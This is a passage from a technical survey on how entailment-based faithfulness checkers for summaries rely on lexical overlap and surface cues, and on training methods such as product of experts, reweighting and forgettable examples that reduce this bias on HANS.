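Sorting summaries by how much they copy gives more direct evidence. *Falsesum* does this for the FactCC test set, which has 1,431 single-sentence summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles with human verdicts. It multiplies coverage (another name for lexical overlap) by density (the average length of the copied runs), with both scaled from 0 to 1. A result near 1 therefore requires long unbroken copying as well as shared words.

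In the group with a median overlap of 0.9, a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI and FactCC's artificial examples had a balanced accuracy near 50%, compared with 73.9% on the whole test set. Most of its errors in that group were unfaithful summaries that it accepted. Summaries that copy this much are usually faithful, so the figure may depend on only a few unfaithful ones. Better accuracy was possible, since a model trained on a different set of artificial errors did better in every group, with its largest lead in this one.

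Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own checker, InFusE. To find evidence for a summary sentence, InFusE ranks the article's sentences by the sum of two entailment probabilities, one from the article sentence to the summary sentence and one in reverse. The reverse direction helps when a summary sentence merges several facts, because it may then entail an article sentence that covers only one of them. The final score is still the entailment probability from article to summary.

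In a plot of faithfulness scores against lexical overlap, unfaithful sentences from summaries of scientific papers and government reports formed two clusters, one low on both measures and the other high on both. Overlap was measured by shared pairs of adjacent words. Because all the sentences were unfaithful, the high scores were errors. One report described memorials with "medium" federal involvement as either on federal land without federal funding, or on nonfederal land with help from a federal agency. The summary swapped the two kinds of land and scored close to 1. Another summary also scored close to 1, although it said that a former Guantanamo detainee had been "released from kuwait", when he had left Guantanamo and faced at least a year in a Kuwaiti rehabilitation centre. By contrast, a summary that replaced the name of the Mérida Initiative with "Civil Standards Initiative" scored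 close to 0.

These examples fit the idea that a new word is easier to catch than a rearrangement. But the plot can't show that overlap alone produced the high scores, because a sentence with one wrong detail has high overlap and is also harder for anyone to catch than one that is wrong throughout.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the length of the premise from one to ten article sentences. The average entailment score of the unfaithful sentences rose as the premise grew, even though each added sentence ranked lower as evidence. This supports the concern that longer premises lead to more false acceptances. When they used whole documents, however, most faithful sentences scored close to zero. The two results are compatible because the whole-document version split long texts into chunks and averaged their scores, so chunks without relevant evidence lowered the average.

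*Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) compared density alone with two trained checkers, FactCC and DAE. DAE tests whether the source entails each grammatical link between words in the summary. On summaries from 16 programs, FactCC's scores correlated at 0.36 with human ratings and 0.59 with density. DAE's scores correlated at 0.38 with human ratings and 0.76 with density. Density, which doesn't measure meaning, correlated with human ratings about as well as DAE did and better than FactCC did.

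The researchers then used each measure to decide which of two programs was more faithful.

| Measure | Correct, all pairs of programs | Correct, faithful programs that copied less |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |

The last column covers programs with a human rating above 4.5 out of 5 and a density below a set limit. All three measures did worse than guessing on these programs, which are the ones a developer would most want to compare. The programs are close in quality, so they are hard for any measure to rank, but reliance on copying seems to be part of the cause. A checker trained to hold less information about density in its internal representation ranked 59.2% of pairs of these programs correctly, compared with 27.7% for the same model without that change.

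### When faithful rewording lowers the score

Evidence on false rejection comes from experiments that reword a summary without changing its meaning, which should leave a reliable score about the same. In Mujahid and colleagues' long-document tests, AlignScore's scores on court judgments dropped sharply after GPT-4o paraphrased or compressed the summaries. Paraphrasing reduces overlap, so the drop is consistent with reverse overlap bias. MiniCheck's scores hardly changed in most of the tests.

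MiniCheck had trouble with negations that left the meaning intact, and UniEval, which evaluates text through a series of yes-or-no questions, had trouble with them on all three datasets. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, saw the same weakness in both checkers on shorter texts. One of their examples rewords a statement that a writer "mistakenly believed" a test was on a certain day to say that the writer did not realise it was not on that day. Because the added negations are themselves a surface cue, these errors are not good evidence of reverse overlap bias.

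Ramprasad and Wallace also compared how harmless edits and real corrections affect checkers' scores. They used unfaithful summaries that people had corrected with as few changes as possible, and had a language model rewrite summaries in ways that should not affect faithfulness. Some checkers' scores moved more after a harmless rewrite than after a correction. The convolutional version of SummaC scored corrected summaries no higher than the originals. GPT-4o-mini, prompted to rate each summary directly, usually scored the corrected version higher, and its scores changed little after harmless edits.

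Both studies measured changes in score rather than verdict. A drop from 0.95 to 0.85 does not change the verdict if the threshold is 0.5, so the results show that scores are unstable but not how often faithful text is wrongly rejected. The rewrites may also contain errors. Mujahid and colleagues checked theirs with an entailment model, which could itself be biased.

A faithful sentence can get a low score even when it overlaps heavily with its source. One of the government reports said that the United States has hundreds and possibly thousands of memorials to "various individuals, groups, and events". The summary copied nearly the whole sentence but wrote "historical events". Annotators had accepted the summary, but the entailment probability was only 0.22. The model apparently treated "historical" as added information, which is defensible under a strict reading of entailment.

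### Surface cues other than overlap

Ramprasad and Wallace also tested whether checkers do well mainly on summaries that are easy to judge from surface features. They trained a small neural network to predict human verdicts without interpreting either text in full. It received six features:

- shared pairs of adjacent words;
- the share of the summary's names and other entities that appear in the source;
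- the share of new words;
- the share of new sentences;
- the similarity of the sentences' BERT representations;
- the length of the source divided by the length of the summary.

When the network was confident, a summary counted as easy if the network was right and hard if it was wrong. All other summaries counted as medium. All six checkers in the study had a lower AUC on hard summaries than on easy ones. The drop was steep for QuestEval and SummaC, and smaller for UniEval, MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini.

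Only the first four of the six features measure some form of overlap, so the result concerns surface cues in general. Hard summaries are those where the surface features point to the wrong verdict, so the drop may come from checkers relying on those features. But the hard group will also include summaries with subtle errors and summaries that annotators labelled wrongly, and even an unbiased checker would score worse on those.

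Another test added an irrelevant sentence from the source to an unfaithful summary. With most of the checkers, this raised the score at least as much as a real correction did. The increase may reflect a bias toward copied text, but averaging could also produce it without any bias, because the copied sentence correctly gets a high score and raises the average.

The checkers' results on the padding test are harder to excuse. Ramprasad and Wallace looked for word pairs that were unusually common in high-scoring summaries and used them to build the phrase "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence asserting that the summary agreed with the document. On SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, these strings alone scored over 0.2 higher than the real summaries. Adding them to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting an error. For many checkers,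 this increase was at least as large as the one from replacing a small summarization model with a large one such as GPT-4.

They give an example for each checker, chosen to show a large effect:

| Checker | Original summary | Added words alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC (convolutional) | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

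For UniEval and MiniCheck, the combined score is almost exactly the average of the original score and the padding's score. In those examples, the padding raises the score because the checker gives empty words a near-perfect score and averages it in. Taking the minimum instead would have left the original score unchanged. The other two combined scores are higher than the average, so averaging alone can't explain them.

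Overlap bias does not explain why padding raises a summary's score. Few news articles contain the words "document" and "discusses", so adding them normally lowers the summary's overlap with the article. The padding hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's scores, although the model sometimes based them on prior knowledge instead of the source.

An example from *FEQA* shows that a false acceptance alone is not enough to diagnose overlap bias. An entailment model gave a score of 73% to a summary saying that inspectors had rated a Wrexham hospital ward "inadequate". The source sentence said only that hospital staff had been under considerable pressure while ambulances waited outside. *FEQA* attributes such errors to overlap, but the two sentences share only the words "hospital" and "Wrexham". They are also about the same topic, which is a different cue from word overlap.

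### Copying as evidence of faithfulness

It is somewhat reasonable for a checker to give some weight to copying, because copying and faithfulness tend to go together in real summaries. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, measured this relationship on Gigaword headlines. They sorted the training headlines into four groups by coverage and trained a copy of BART on each. Three crowdworkers then judged each model's headlines for 200 articles.

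| Training headlines | Coverage of generated headlines | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Least copied quarter | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Most copied quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| All headlines | 76.1% | 83.3% |

The odds that a headline was faithful were about three times as high for the model that copied most as for the one that copied least. It would be reasonable to use copying as evidence when judging a headline without reading the article. But a checker has the article and needs to determine whether it supports the headline's claim, so copying is useful evidence only to the extent that the checker can't determine this from the text.

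The errors may not come mainly from rewording. Headlines that share few words with the lead are also more likely to contain information that the lead lacks, so the first model probably learned to invent details as well as to paraphrase. When the researchers used the human judgments to pick the least copied faithful headline from the four models, coverage was only 63.6% but faithfulness was 98.0%. So at least one of the four models had usually written a faithful headline, often without much copying.

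A better summarizer can also reword more and make fewer mistakes. *FEQA* had annotators judge sentences written by programs trained on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, excluding exact copies and unbroken extracts. In an older program's sentences, 13% of three-word sequences did not appear in the article, and annotators judged 70% of the sentences faithful. For a program based on BERT, the figures were 39% and 95%. Word overlap is a worse guide to faithfulness when programs copy very little. Overlap scores had correlations of about 0.12 to 0.16 with human judgments on the CNN and *Daily Mail* sentences, but no significant correlation on the BBC summaries.

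Even where copying is good evidence of faithfulness on average, it may be useless for finding errors. Suppose a publisher checks 1,000 headlines, 950 of them faithful, and accepts only those that take at least 90% of their words from the article. The 50 unfaithful headlines all recombine the article's words, so they all pass.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful, using the article's words | 900 | 0 |
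| Faithful, reworded | 0 | 50 |
| Unfaithful, recombining the article's words | 50 | 0 |

The check classifies 900 of the 1,000 headlines correctly, an accuracy of 90%, but it misses all 50 unfaithful headlines and wrongly flags 50 faithful ones. Its balanced accuracy is the mean of its accuracy on faithful headlines (94.7%) and on unfaithful ones (0%), or 47.4%. Accepting every headline would score 50%.

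In Falke and colleagues' study, the program that copied most had errors in 8% of its summaries, and *FEQA* found that fewer than 1% of their words were not in the source. A check based on overlap would accept nearly all of these summaries and be right about 92% of the time, but it would miss nearly all the errors. Readers can therefore learn little about overlap bias from a published accuracy figure without separate figures for unfaithful summaries that copy and faithful ones that don't.

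### Choosing and training summarizers by the score

If a program generates several headlines and keeps the one with the highest score, a biased checker will favour copying even when every candidate is faithful. Suppose an article supports both "Council to close library", which copies its wording and scores 0.95, and "Town to lose its library", which rephrases it and scores 0.80. The program will choose the first. If the score is also a training reward, the program will learn to copy more often.

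Ladhak and colleagues found that the average scores of three automatic checkers rose with the coverage of the headlines. A developer who sees a score rise can't tell whether the program has become more accurate or just copies more. The researchers proposed comparing any new method with a control that copies the same amount. Their control is a line through the results of four BART models, which shows the faithfulness to expect at each level of coverage.

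They applied this test to two methods for improving faithfulness. Loss truncation drops training examples that the model predicts very poorly, since these often contain unsupported information. The other method trains only on the words that DAE labels as supported.

| Method | Coverage | Judged faithful | Expected at that coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
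| Training on words DAE accepts | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

The last column is a straight-line estimate between the two nearest control models. Both methods beat ordinary training, but neither beat a model that copied as much. With 200 articles, each figure has a margin of error of about five points, so the experiment could have missed a small real improvement.

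The selector in the last row was Ladhak and colleagues' method. They retrained FactCC on human judgments of headlines, then from four candidates chose the least copied one that the retrained model accepted. This reverses the usual incentive to copy, since copying earns no further credit once a headline passes. The selector's headlines copied much less than those from ordinary training and were about as faithful.

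Copying alone seems unlikely to explain the whole gain in Matsumaru and colleagues' headline experiment. On Ladhak and colleagues' line, the extra copying on Gigaword would add only about one point of faithfulness, whereas the human judge found a gain of eight. However, the two studies used different programs and judges, and the gain itself is uncertain.

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, tested directly what happens when entailment is the reward. They started with a T5 summarizer trained on the one-sentence BBC summaries. The program wrote a summary, an entailment model scored it against the article, and training made high-scoring summaries more likely. Without a restraint, the program might learn to copy a sentence or write something too vague to be wrong. The researchers therefore added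 a penalty for moving too far from the original summarizer:

reward = (1 − α) · log P(entailment) + α · log(p₀ / p)

Here p₀ is the original summarizer's probability for the chosen words, and p is the new summarizer's. A larger α keeps the new summarizer closer to the original. The researchers used α values of 0.1 and 0.2, and with 0.2 they also made the summarizer's word choices less random.

| Training | Accepted by entailment model | Judged supported by people | Coverage | Length in tokens |
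|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9% | 27.3% | 68.9% | 21.7 |
| Ordinary, on filtered data | 74.5% | 31.3% | 69.2% | 20.7 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 72.1% | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 75.0% | 17.7 |

The reward increased copying, by six points with the weaker penalty, and the summaries became 18% shorter. But the share of summaries that people judged to be supported doubled, a gain of 29 points. In Ladhak and colleagues' headline data, six more points of coverage came with one to five more points of faithfulness, so copying probably explains only a small part of the gain. Shortening may explain more, because a summary with fewer details has fewer chances to be wrong. Even so, the share that people said captured the main point rose from 61.6% to 78.0%.

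The reward did not increase copying on every kind of text. When the researchers trained a program on Reddit posts and ran it on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, the reward slightly reduced the average length of copied passages, from 5.5 to 5.3. The entailment model may have helped, since it was the largest version of T5 and was trained on ANLI, a dataset whose writers looked for examples that existing models got wrong. A smaller model trained only on MNLI could well have rewarded copying more.

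The entailment model was still far too lenient, accepting 94.7% of the final summaries when people judged only 56.6% to be supported. The gap was 37 points before the reward training and 38 afterwards, so there is little sign that the program had learned to exploit the model's mistakes. But a developer relying on the model would have concluded that about one summary in 20 was unfaithful, when people found a problem in more than two out of five.

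## Training methods that reduce overlap bias

Very few pairs in MNLI contradict the lexical overlap heuristic, so a model makes few errors there by following it. Researchers can add more of these counterexamples or change the training to give the existing ones more weight. They have mostly tested these methods on HANS, where every hypothesis has full overlap with its premise, and not on summaries.

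### Adding counterexamples

McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new pairs from the same thirty templates as HANS, without repeating any of its examples. Adding them made MNLI's training set about 8% larger. BERT trained on the larger set did very well on HANS, and its accuracy on MNLI rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. Decomposable attention, which can't use word order, fell from 72.4% to 66.0% on MNLI. It probably couldn't distinguish many of the new pairs that had opposite labels.

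To check whether BERT got this result by memorising the templates, the researchers left some templates out of the added data and tested BERT on those. It did well on sentences that open with an adverb such as "certainly" or "probably". But its accuracy was 0% on entailed passives, where, for example, "The lawyer was advised by the actor" entails "The actor advised the lawyer". The added data still included many passives that were not entailed, so BERT had probably learned that a passive premise means non-entailment. That would be a bad shortcut for a headline check, because headlines often turn a passive sentence into an active one.

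The extra pairs also helped on a set of comparisons written by other researchers, such as whether one animal is nastier than another. The gain was large for short sentences but modest for long ones. McCoy and colleagues suspect this is because most HANS sentences are short. If so, the benefit could be small for news sentences too.

Min and colleagues made their counterexamples by swapping the subject and object of MNLI hypotheses. For example, the original hypothesis "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became the premise, and "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" became the new hypothesis, with the label neutral. Some labels were wrong. For instance, if the buyer met the seller, the seller probably met the buyer. Even so, adding 1,215 of these pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs in HANS from 28% to 73%, and its MNLI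 accuracy stayed at 84%. Its accuracy on the entailed pairs fell to about the same level as on the non-entailed ones.

BERT got every subject and object swap in HANS right with 405 added pairs, and 53% of them right with 101. Randomly shuffled sentences didn't help, so the examples had to be grammatical enough to teach something about word order. The method needs only ordinary sentences, so a publisher could make counterexamples from its own articles. Min and colleagues warn that sentences from another domain might lower accuracy on MNLI, but that would matter little to a newsroom.

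Automatic rewriting doesn't easily produce non-entailed pairs with full overlap. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a rewriter instructed to increase overlap raised it by 0.32 on average, but at most 2.1% of the accepted rewrites were pairs of this kind. A crude grammatical swap produces one nearly every time.

### Product of experts

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, left the data alone and changed the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. They first train a bias model, which sees only surface features. For HANS, this is a linear classifier with five features:

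- whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise;
- whether all its words occur in the premise;
- the lexical overlap;
- two measures of how close the words of the two texts are in meaning.

The main model, BERT, then trains together with the bias model. If b is the bias model's probabilities for the labels and p is BERT's, the combined prediction is

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

which amounts to multiplying the two probabilities for each label and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Training adjusts only BERT, and BERT makes its predictions alone at test time.

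Suppose there are two labels, the bias model sees full overlap and gives entailment a probability of 0.9, and BERT is undecided at 0.5. The products are 0.45 for entailment and 0.05 for non-entailment, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label:

| | Ordinary loss | Product-of-experts loss |
|---|---|---|
| Typical pair (entailed) | 0.69 | 0.11 |
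| Counterexample (not entailed) | 0.69 | 2.30 |

Now suppose there are nine typical pairs for every counterexample, close to the ratio in MNLI, and BERT adopts the shortcut by moving its own probability to 0.9. In ordinary training, the total loss on the ten pairs falls from 6.93 to 3.25, so training favors the shortcut. With the product of experts, the total rises from 3.25 to 4.52. The bias model already supplies everything that overlap can contribute, so when BERT relies on overlap too, the loss on the counterexample rises by more than the combined loss on the typical pairs falls.

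The mathematical justification for training with a bias model assumes that, once the label is known, the surface features carry no information about the rest of the pair. Clark and colleagues tested a case where this is false by adding two tokens to MNLI hypotheses. The first, at the start, usually indicated the label, and the second, at the end, showed whether the first was reliable. When the first token was unreliable, the main model gave the indicated label a probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would give it 33%. The main model had learned to offset the bias model's predictions, and it kept doing so at test time, when the bias model is removed. A headline check with this fault would score headlines lower for copying words from the article.

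In a variant called learned-mixin, BERT learns how much weight to give the bias model for each pair. This solved the problem in the artificial test, but on HANS it reached only 64.0% accuracy, compared with 67.9% for the plain product and 62.4% for ordinary training. BERT can still learn the shortcut by setting the weight close to zero. A penalty to discourage this raised accuracy to 66.2%, but the researchers had to choose its strength on the test set.

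### How strong the bias model should be

Listing surface features requires knowing the shortcut in advance. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, avoided this requirement by using a small pretrained model, TinyBERT, as the bias model. It has 4 million parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million, and they expected it to learn little besides shortcuts. On HANS, TinyBERT was right on 99.8% of the entailed pairs and 0.4% of the others. They also sorted 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence. In about half, it had predicted entailment, mostly for pairs with many shared words. In most of the rest, it had predicted contradiction because the hypothesis contained a negation.

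The choice of bias model has a large effect on the result:

| Bias model used to train BERT | MNLI | HANS, entailed pairs | HANS, non-entailed pairs | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% | 62.4% |
| TinyBERT, with some ordinary loss added | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% | 67.9% |
| TinyBERT | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% | 68.8% |
| Overlap features (Clark and colleagues) | 83.0% | 64.7% | 71.2% | 67.9% |
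| A BERT with 41 million parameters | 28% | 3% | 97% | 50% |

In the three middle rows, the mean stays almost constant at 68% or 69%, while accuracy on non-entailed pairs rises from 41% to 71%. The product of experts therefore makes BERT about six points better at telling entailed pairs from non-entailed ones. Beyond that, higher accuracy on non-entailed pairs comes with lower accuracy on entailed pairs, so a paper that reports only the non-entailed figure can make almost any version look good.

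The last row shows the effect of a bias model that is too capable. The bias model classifies most of the training data correctly for good reasons, so the main model learns mainly from the bias model's mistakes and rejects nearly everything. It scores 28% on MNLI, which is worse than guessing among three labels.

### Reweighting and confidence regularisation

A simpler method, reweighting, multiplies the loss on each pair by 1 minus the probability that the bias model gives to the correct label. In the worked example, a typical pair gets a weight of 0.1 and a counterexample gets 0.9. Clark and colleagues included reweighting only as a baseline, but with BERT it scored 69.2% on HANS, higher than their own methods. Results varied a lot between runs, so its lead of about a point over the product of experts is probably not meaningful. Reweighting does not help if the bias model gives the correct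 label about the same probability for every pair, because the weights are then similar.

Both methods make BERT learn less from typical pairs, which make up most of the data. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) found that a product-of-experts model lost MNLI accuracy mainly on the pairs that the bias model could solve. Putting the bias model back at test time restored the accuracy but also the poor performance on HANS.

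Their own method, confidence regularisation, keeps every pair in play but asks for less confidence on the easy ones. It works in four steps:

1. Train a bias model on overlap features, and let β be the probability it gives to a pair's correct label.
2. Train an ordinary BERT, called the teacher, and record its probabilities for each training pair.
3. Raise each of the teacher's probabilities to the power 1 − β, and rescale them to add up to 1.
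4. Train a new BERT to reproduce these softened probabilities instead of the original labels.

For a typical pair with β = 0.9, to which the teacher assigns an entailment probability of 0.95, the new target is only 0.57. The new BERT is therefore still trained to favor entailment, but not to predict it with near certainty because of overlap. For a counterexample with β = 0.1, to which the teacher correctly assigns a non-entailment probability of 0.95, the target stays high at 0.93.

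In step 4, the correct label affects the target only through β, so if the teacher gets a counterexample wrong, the new model learns the same mistake at almost full strength. Such cases should be rare, because the teacher has trained on those same pairs with their correct labels.

Accuracy on HANS rose from 61.1% to 69.1%, while MNLI stayed at 84.3%. Accuracy rose 14 points on the subsequence pairs and 9 on the constituent pairs, but only from 72.4% to 73.3% on the lexical overlap pairs, which rearrange words, as in a headline that reverses who did what to whom. These averages cover both labels, so they may hide a larger improvement on the non-entailed pairs and a loss on the entailed ones.

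Some of the benefit is also unrelated to overlap, because training a new BERT on the teacher's unsoftened probabilities already raised accuracy on HANS to 64.4%. But the method helps anyone who has to choose a threshold, because it reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on MNLI from 9.0 points to 5.4. With the product of experts, the gap was 7.7 points.

### Training again on forgotten examples

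In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) looked for counterexamples without defining a shortcut. They trained a simple model that averages the word vectors in each sentence and so ignores word order. After each of five passes through MNLI, they recorded which pairs the model got right. They called a pair forgettable if the model got it right after one pass but wrong after a later one, or never got it right.

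The forgettable pairs numbered 63,390, or 16% of the training set. In MNLI as a whole, entailed pairs share more words than the others, but among the forgettable pairs they share slightly fewer. BERT then trained for three passes on all the data and three more on the forgettable pairs alone. Accuracy rose from 62.9% to 70.5% on HANS and fell from 84.4% to 83.1% on MNLI. Using the same number of randomly chosen pairs for the second stage gave only 63.6% on HANS, so extra training doesn't explain the gain.

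Rajaee and colleagues found that the few pairs resembling HANS contribute little to the gain from training on the forgettable set. They removed all 782 non-entailed pairs with full overlap from the set. (They must count overlap more loosely than McCoy and colleagues, who found only 261 such pairs in the entire training set.) BERT's accuracy on HANS dropped only from 73.8% to 71.7%, still well above the 63.9% from ordinary training, and RoBERTa's did not drop. Removing all 6,350 non-entailed pairs with an overlap of 0.8 or more had a similarly small effect on overall accuracy. Nobody has established why the gain persists without these pairs, but perhaps the rest of the set weakens the general link between overlap and entailment enough to stop BERT from extending it to full overlap.

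### A generative classifier

Asael and colleagues reversed the task. An ordinary classifier reads two texts and predicts the label, whereas their model receives the label and predicts part of the texts. Let B be the pair with every word hidden that does not occur in both texts, and R the hidden words. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a label y:

p(y | B, R) ∝ p(R | y, B) · p(y | B)

The last term, the probability of each label given only the shared words, is the bias. The researchers set it to one third for every label. To classify a pair, the system picks the label under which the hidden words are most probable.

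The generative classifier avoided the bias but performed poorly. It got 63.7% of ordinary MNLI pairs right, compared with 86.4% for a standard classifier built on the same pretrained model. Even on the pairs where overlap points to the wrong answer, it scored 65.6% and the standard classifier scored 79.7%. Part of the problem is that the generative model has to learn to predict whole sentences when only a few words decide the label. In one dataset with human explanations, people marked fewer than 21% of the premise's words as relevant.

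The classifier scored 50.7% on the lexical overlap pairs in HANS, about the same as guessing. Asael and colleagues point out that most words are hidden in the training pairs and almost none in HANS. A more basic problem seems to be that the method treats word order as part of the bias. "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors" contain the same words in a different order, so nothing is hidden and every label is in principle equally probable. The method could therefore never catch a headline that swaps who did what in this way.

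A further stage of ordinary training on the labels raised MNLI accuracy to 79.9% but also restored some of the bias. Accuracy was then 4.9 points lower on the pairs where overlap misleads, compared with a gap of 6.7 points for the standard classifier.

### The methods side by side

The studies above started from different versions of BERT, and their HANS scores vary from run to run. Rajaee and colleagues compared three methods under the same conditions: training for twenty passes through MNLI instead of three, adding a second stage of training on forgettable examples, and using a product of experts with TinyBERT. They also tested on WANLI, a set of sentence pairs that GPT-3 generated and people then checked.

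| Model and training | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed | HANS, all | WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 84.2% | 98.5% | 29.3% | 63.9% | 56.9% |
| BERT, twenty passes | 83.4% | 99.0% | 32.6% | 65.8% | 58.0% |
| BERT, forgettable examples | 82.7% | 91.8% | 55.9% | 73.8% | 59.0% |
| BERT, product of experts | 80.0% | 71.6% | 62.2% | 66.9% | 71.6% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 87.2% | 98.5% | 48.2% | 73.3% | 59.7% |
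| RoBERTa, twenty passes | 86.9% | 97.8% | 48.2% | 73.0% | 60.3% |
| RoBERTa, forgettable examples | 85.6% | 88.1% | 69.7% | 78.9% | 62.0% |
| RoBERTa, product of experts | 84.6% | 79.3% | 71.4% | 77.0% | 73.4% |

With the product of experts, BERT gains 33 points on non-entailed pairs but loses 27 on entailed pairs and 4.2 on MNLI. Forgettable examples give most of the same gain with a much smaller loss, so they look like the better choice on HANS. The product of experts is far ahead on WANLI, which could mean it teaches BERT something more general. But a model may also score better on WANLI just by answering "entailment" less often, and Rajaee and colleagues don't split the WANLI figure by label.

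The difference between the methods is easier to see in headlines. Suppose 1,000 headlines consist entirely of the article's words, 950 of them are faithful, and the models do as well on them as on HANS:

| BERT's training | Faithful headlines rejected | Unfaithful headlines caught |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 of 950 | 15 of 50 |
| Forgettable examples | 78 of 950 | 28 of 50 |
| Product of experts | 270 of 950 | 31 of 50 |

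The product of experts catches 16 more false headlines than ordinary training, but only about one in ten of its rejections is correct. A publisher could also make an ordinary model reject more headlines, without retraining it, by raising the threshold for accepting one. These accuracy figures come from taking each model's most probable label, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement a higher threshold alone would have given.

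More recent results are just as uneven. In *UNMASK*, the product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs from 9.5% to 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 19 points between runs, but accuracy on subsequence pairs reached only 15.3%. The loss on entailed pairs was small this time. *UNMASK* reports accuracy above 97% on them, although the overall score it reports implies about 95%. LEACE, which erases information from a model's internal representation, did better on the subsequence pairs but cut accuracy on entailed pairs to 72.2%.

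A model can score better on HANS and still represent overlap internally. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, trained a simple classifier to tell from BERT's internal representation whether a pair had full overlap. The classifier was right 88.8% of the time for ordinary BERT and 93.6% for a debiased version, whose accuracy on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs had risen from 38.9% to 75.3%. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a model may need to represent overlap to detect when it is misleading. But because the information is still easy to extract, further training on real summaries, where copying and faithfulness go together, might bring the shortcut back.

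### Reworded headlines

Debiasing does not improve the checking of headlines that use different words from the article. Rajaee and colleagues tested their three methods on SNLI pairs at every level of overlap. At full overlap, all three improved accuracy on non-entailed pairs. At low overlap, where ordinary BERT recognises little more than half of the entailed pairs, the three methods performed about as badly as ordinary training or slightly worse.

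This is somewhat surprising, because an entailed pair with little overlap is also a counterexample, so the product of experts should give it extra weight. A likely explanation is that many of these pairs also require knowledge, such as that poker is a card game, which extra weight can't supply.

For a publisher whose headlines are abstractive, switching to a debiased model could therefore make the check worse. The model would still reject faithful headlines that reword the article, like "Town to lose its library", and would reject more of the faithful headlines that copy it. If the publisher also uses the score to choose among candidate headlines, the preference for copying might shrink, but only because faithful copies would score lower. Such a publisher needs a model that is better at recognising paraphrases, and none of these methods is designed to improve that.

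### From HANS to headlines

No study appears to have tested an entailment model debiased in one of these ways on headlines or summaries. The gains on HANS may not carry over to faithfulness checking, since an article is a much longer premise than any sentence in HANS. An easy first test would be to run a debiased BERT on Falke and colleagues' 373 pairs of correct and incorrect summary sentences, and see whether it ranks the incorrect sentence higher in fewer pairs than ordinary BERT did.

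Debiasing work since 2025 has mostly used the same benchmarks. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) found that large language models still tend to predict entailment on HANS after ordinary fine-tuning, and that changing the training data so that overlap no longer predicts the label reduces this tendency. *DBR* (2025) reports better results on HANS with no loss on the original data, using a bias model that is given only the words most strongly associated with each label. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports a loss of only 0.2 points of accuracy, but its bias model was given only the hypothesis, so it could not learn about overlap.

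Another way to counter overlap bias when scoring generated text is to penalize overlap. *From Articles to Premises* (2026) takes statements from fact-checking articles, rewrites them to make sense on their own, and scores each against its source sentence with an entailment model and an overlap penalty. The penalty suits this task because a good rewrite should add context. In a headline check, it could not help distinguish "Council to close library" from a false headline made of the same article's words, because it would apply equally to both.

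The closest evidence on summaries is that the *Falsesum* model was more accurate on summaries that copy heavily from their source. That improvement came from new training examples with whole documents as premises, not from any of the methods above.

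## Training checkers on false summaries that resemble true ones

The training examples in *Falsesum* pair each article with a true summary and a false one that resembles it. If the two summaries share about the same number of words with the article, a model can't tell them apart by lexical overlap.

The invented library article supports "Council voted to close library" but not "Residents voted to close library", and both headlines consist entirely of its words. A model trained on both headlines that uses only overlap must give them the same entailment probability, p. Its average loss is −½(ln p + ln(1 − p)). The lowest average loss it can reach is 0.69, at p = 0.5, which is the same as guessing. In MNLI, 89% of the pairs with full overlap are entailment, so setting p to 0.89 reduces the same model's average loss on those pairs to 0.35.

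### Errors made by rule

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, generated examples by rule to train their checker, FactCC. A program picks a random sentence from a CNN or *Daily Mail* article. This sentence is a true example, and so is a paraphrase that the program makes by translating it into another language and back. The program then makes false versions in four ways:

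- It swaps a name for another from the article, so that "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" becomes "Charlton coach Bordeaux".
- It swaps a number or date in the same way, so that a $12.6 million debt becomes $3.45 million.
- It swaps a pronoun, so that "his estranged wife" becomes "your estranged wife".
- It adds or removes a negation, so that "Snow was predicted" becomes "Snow wasn't predicted".

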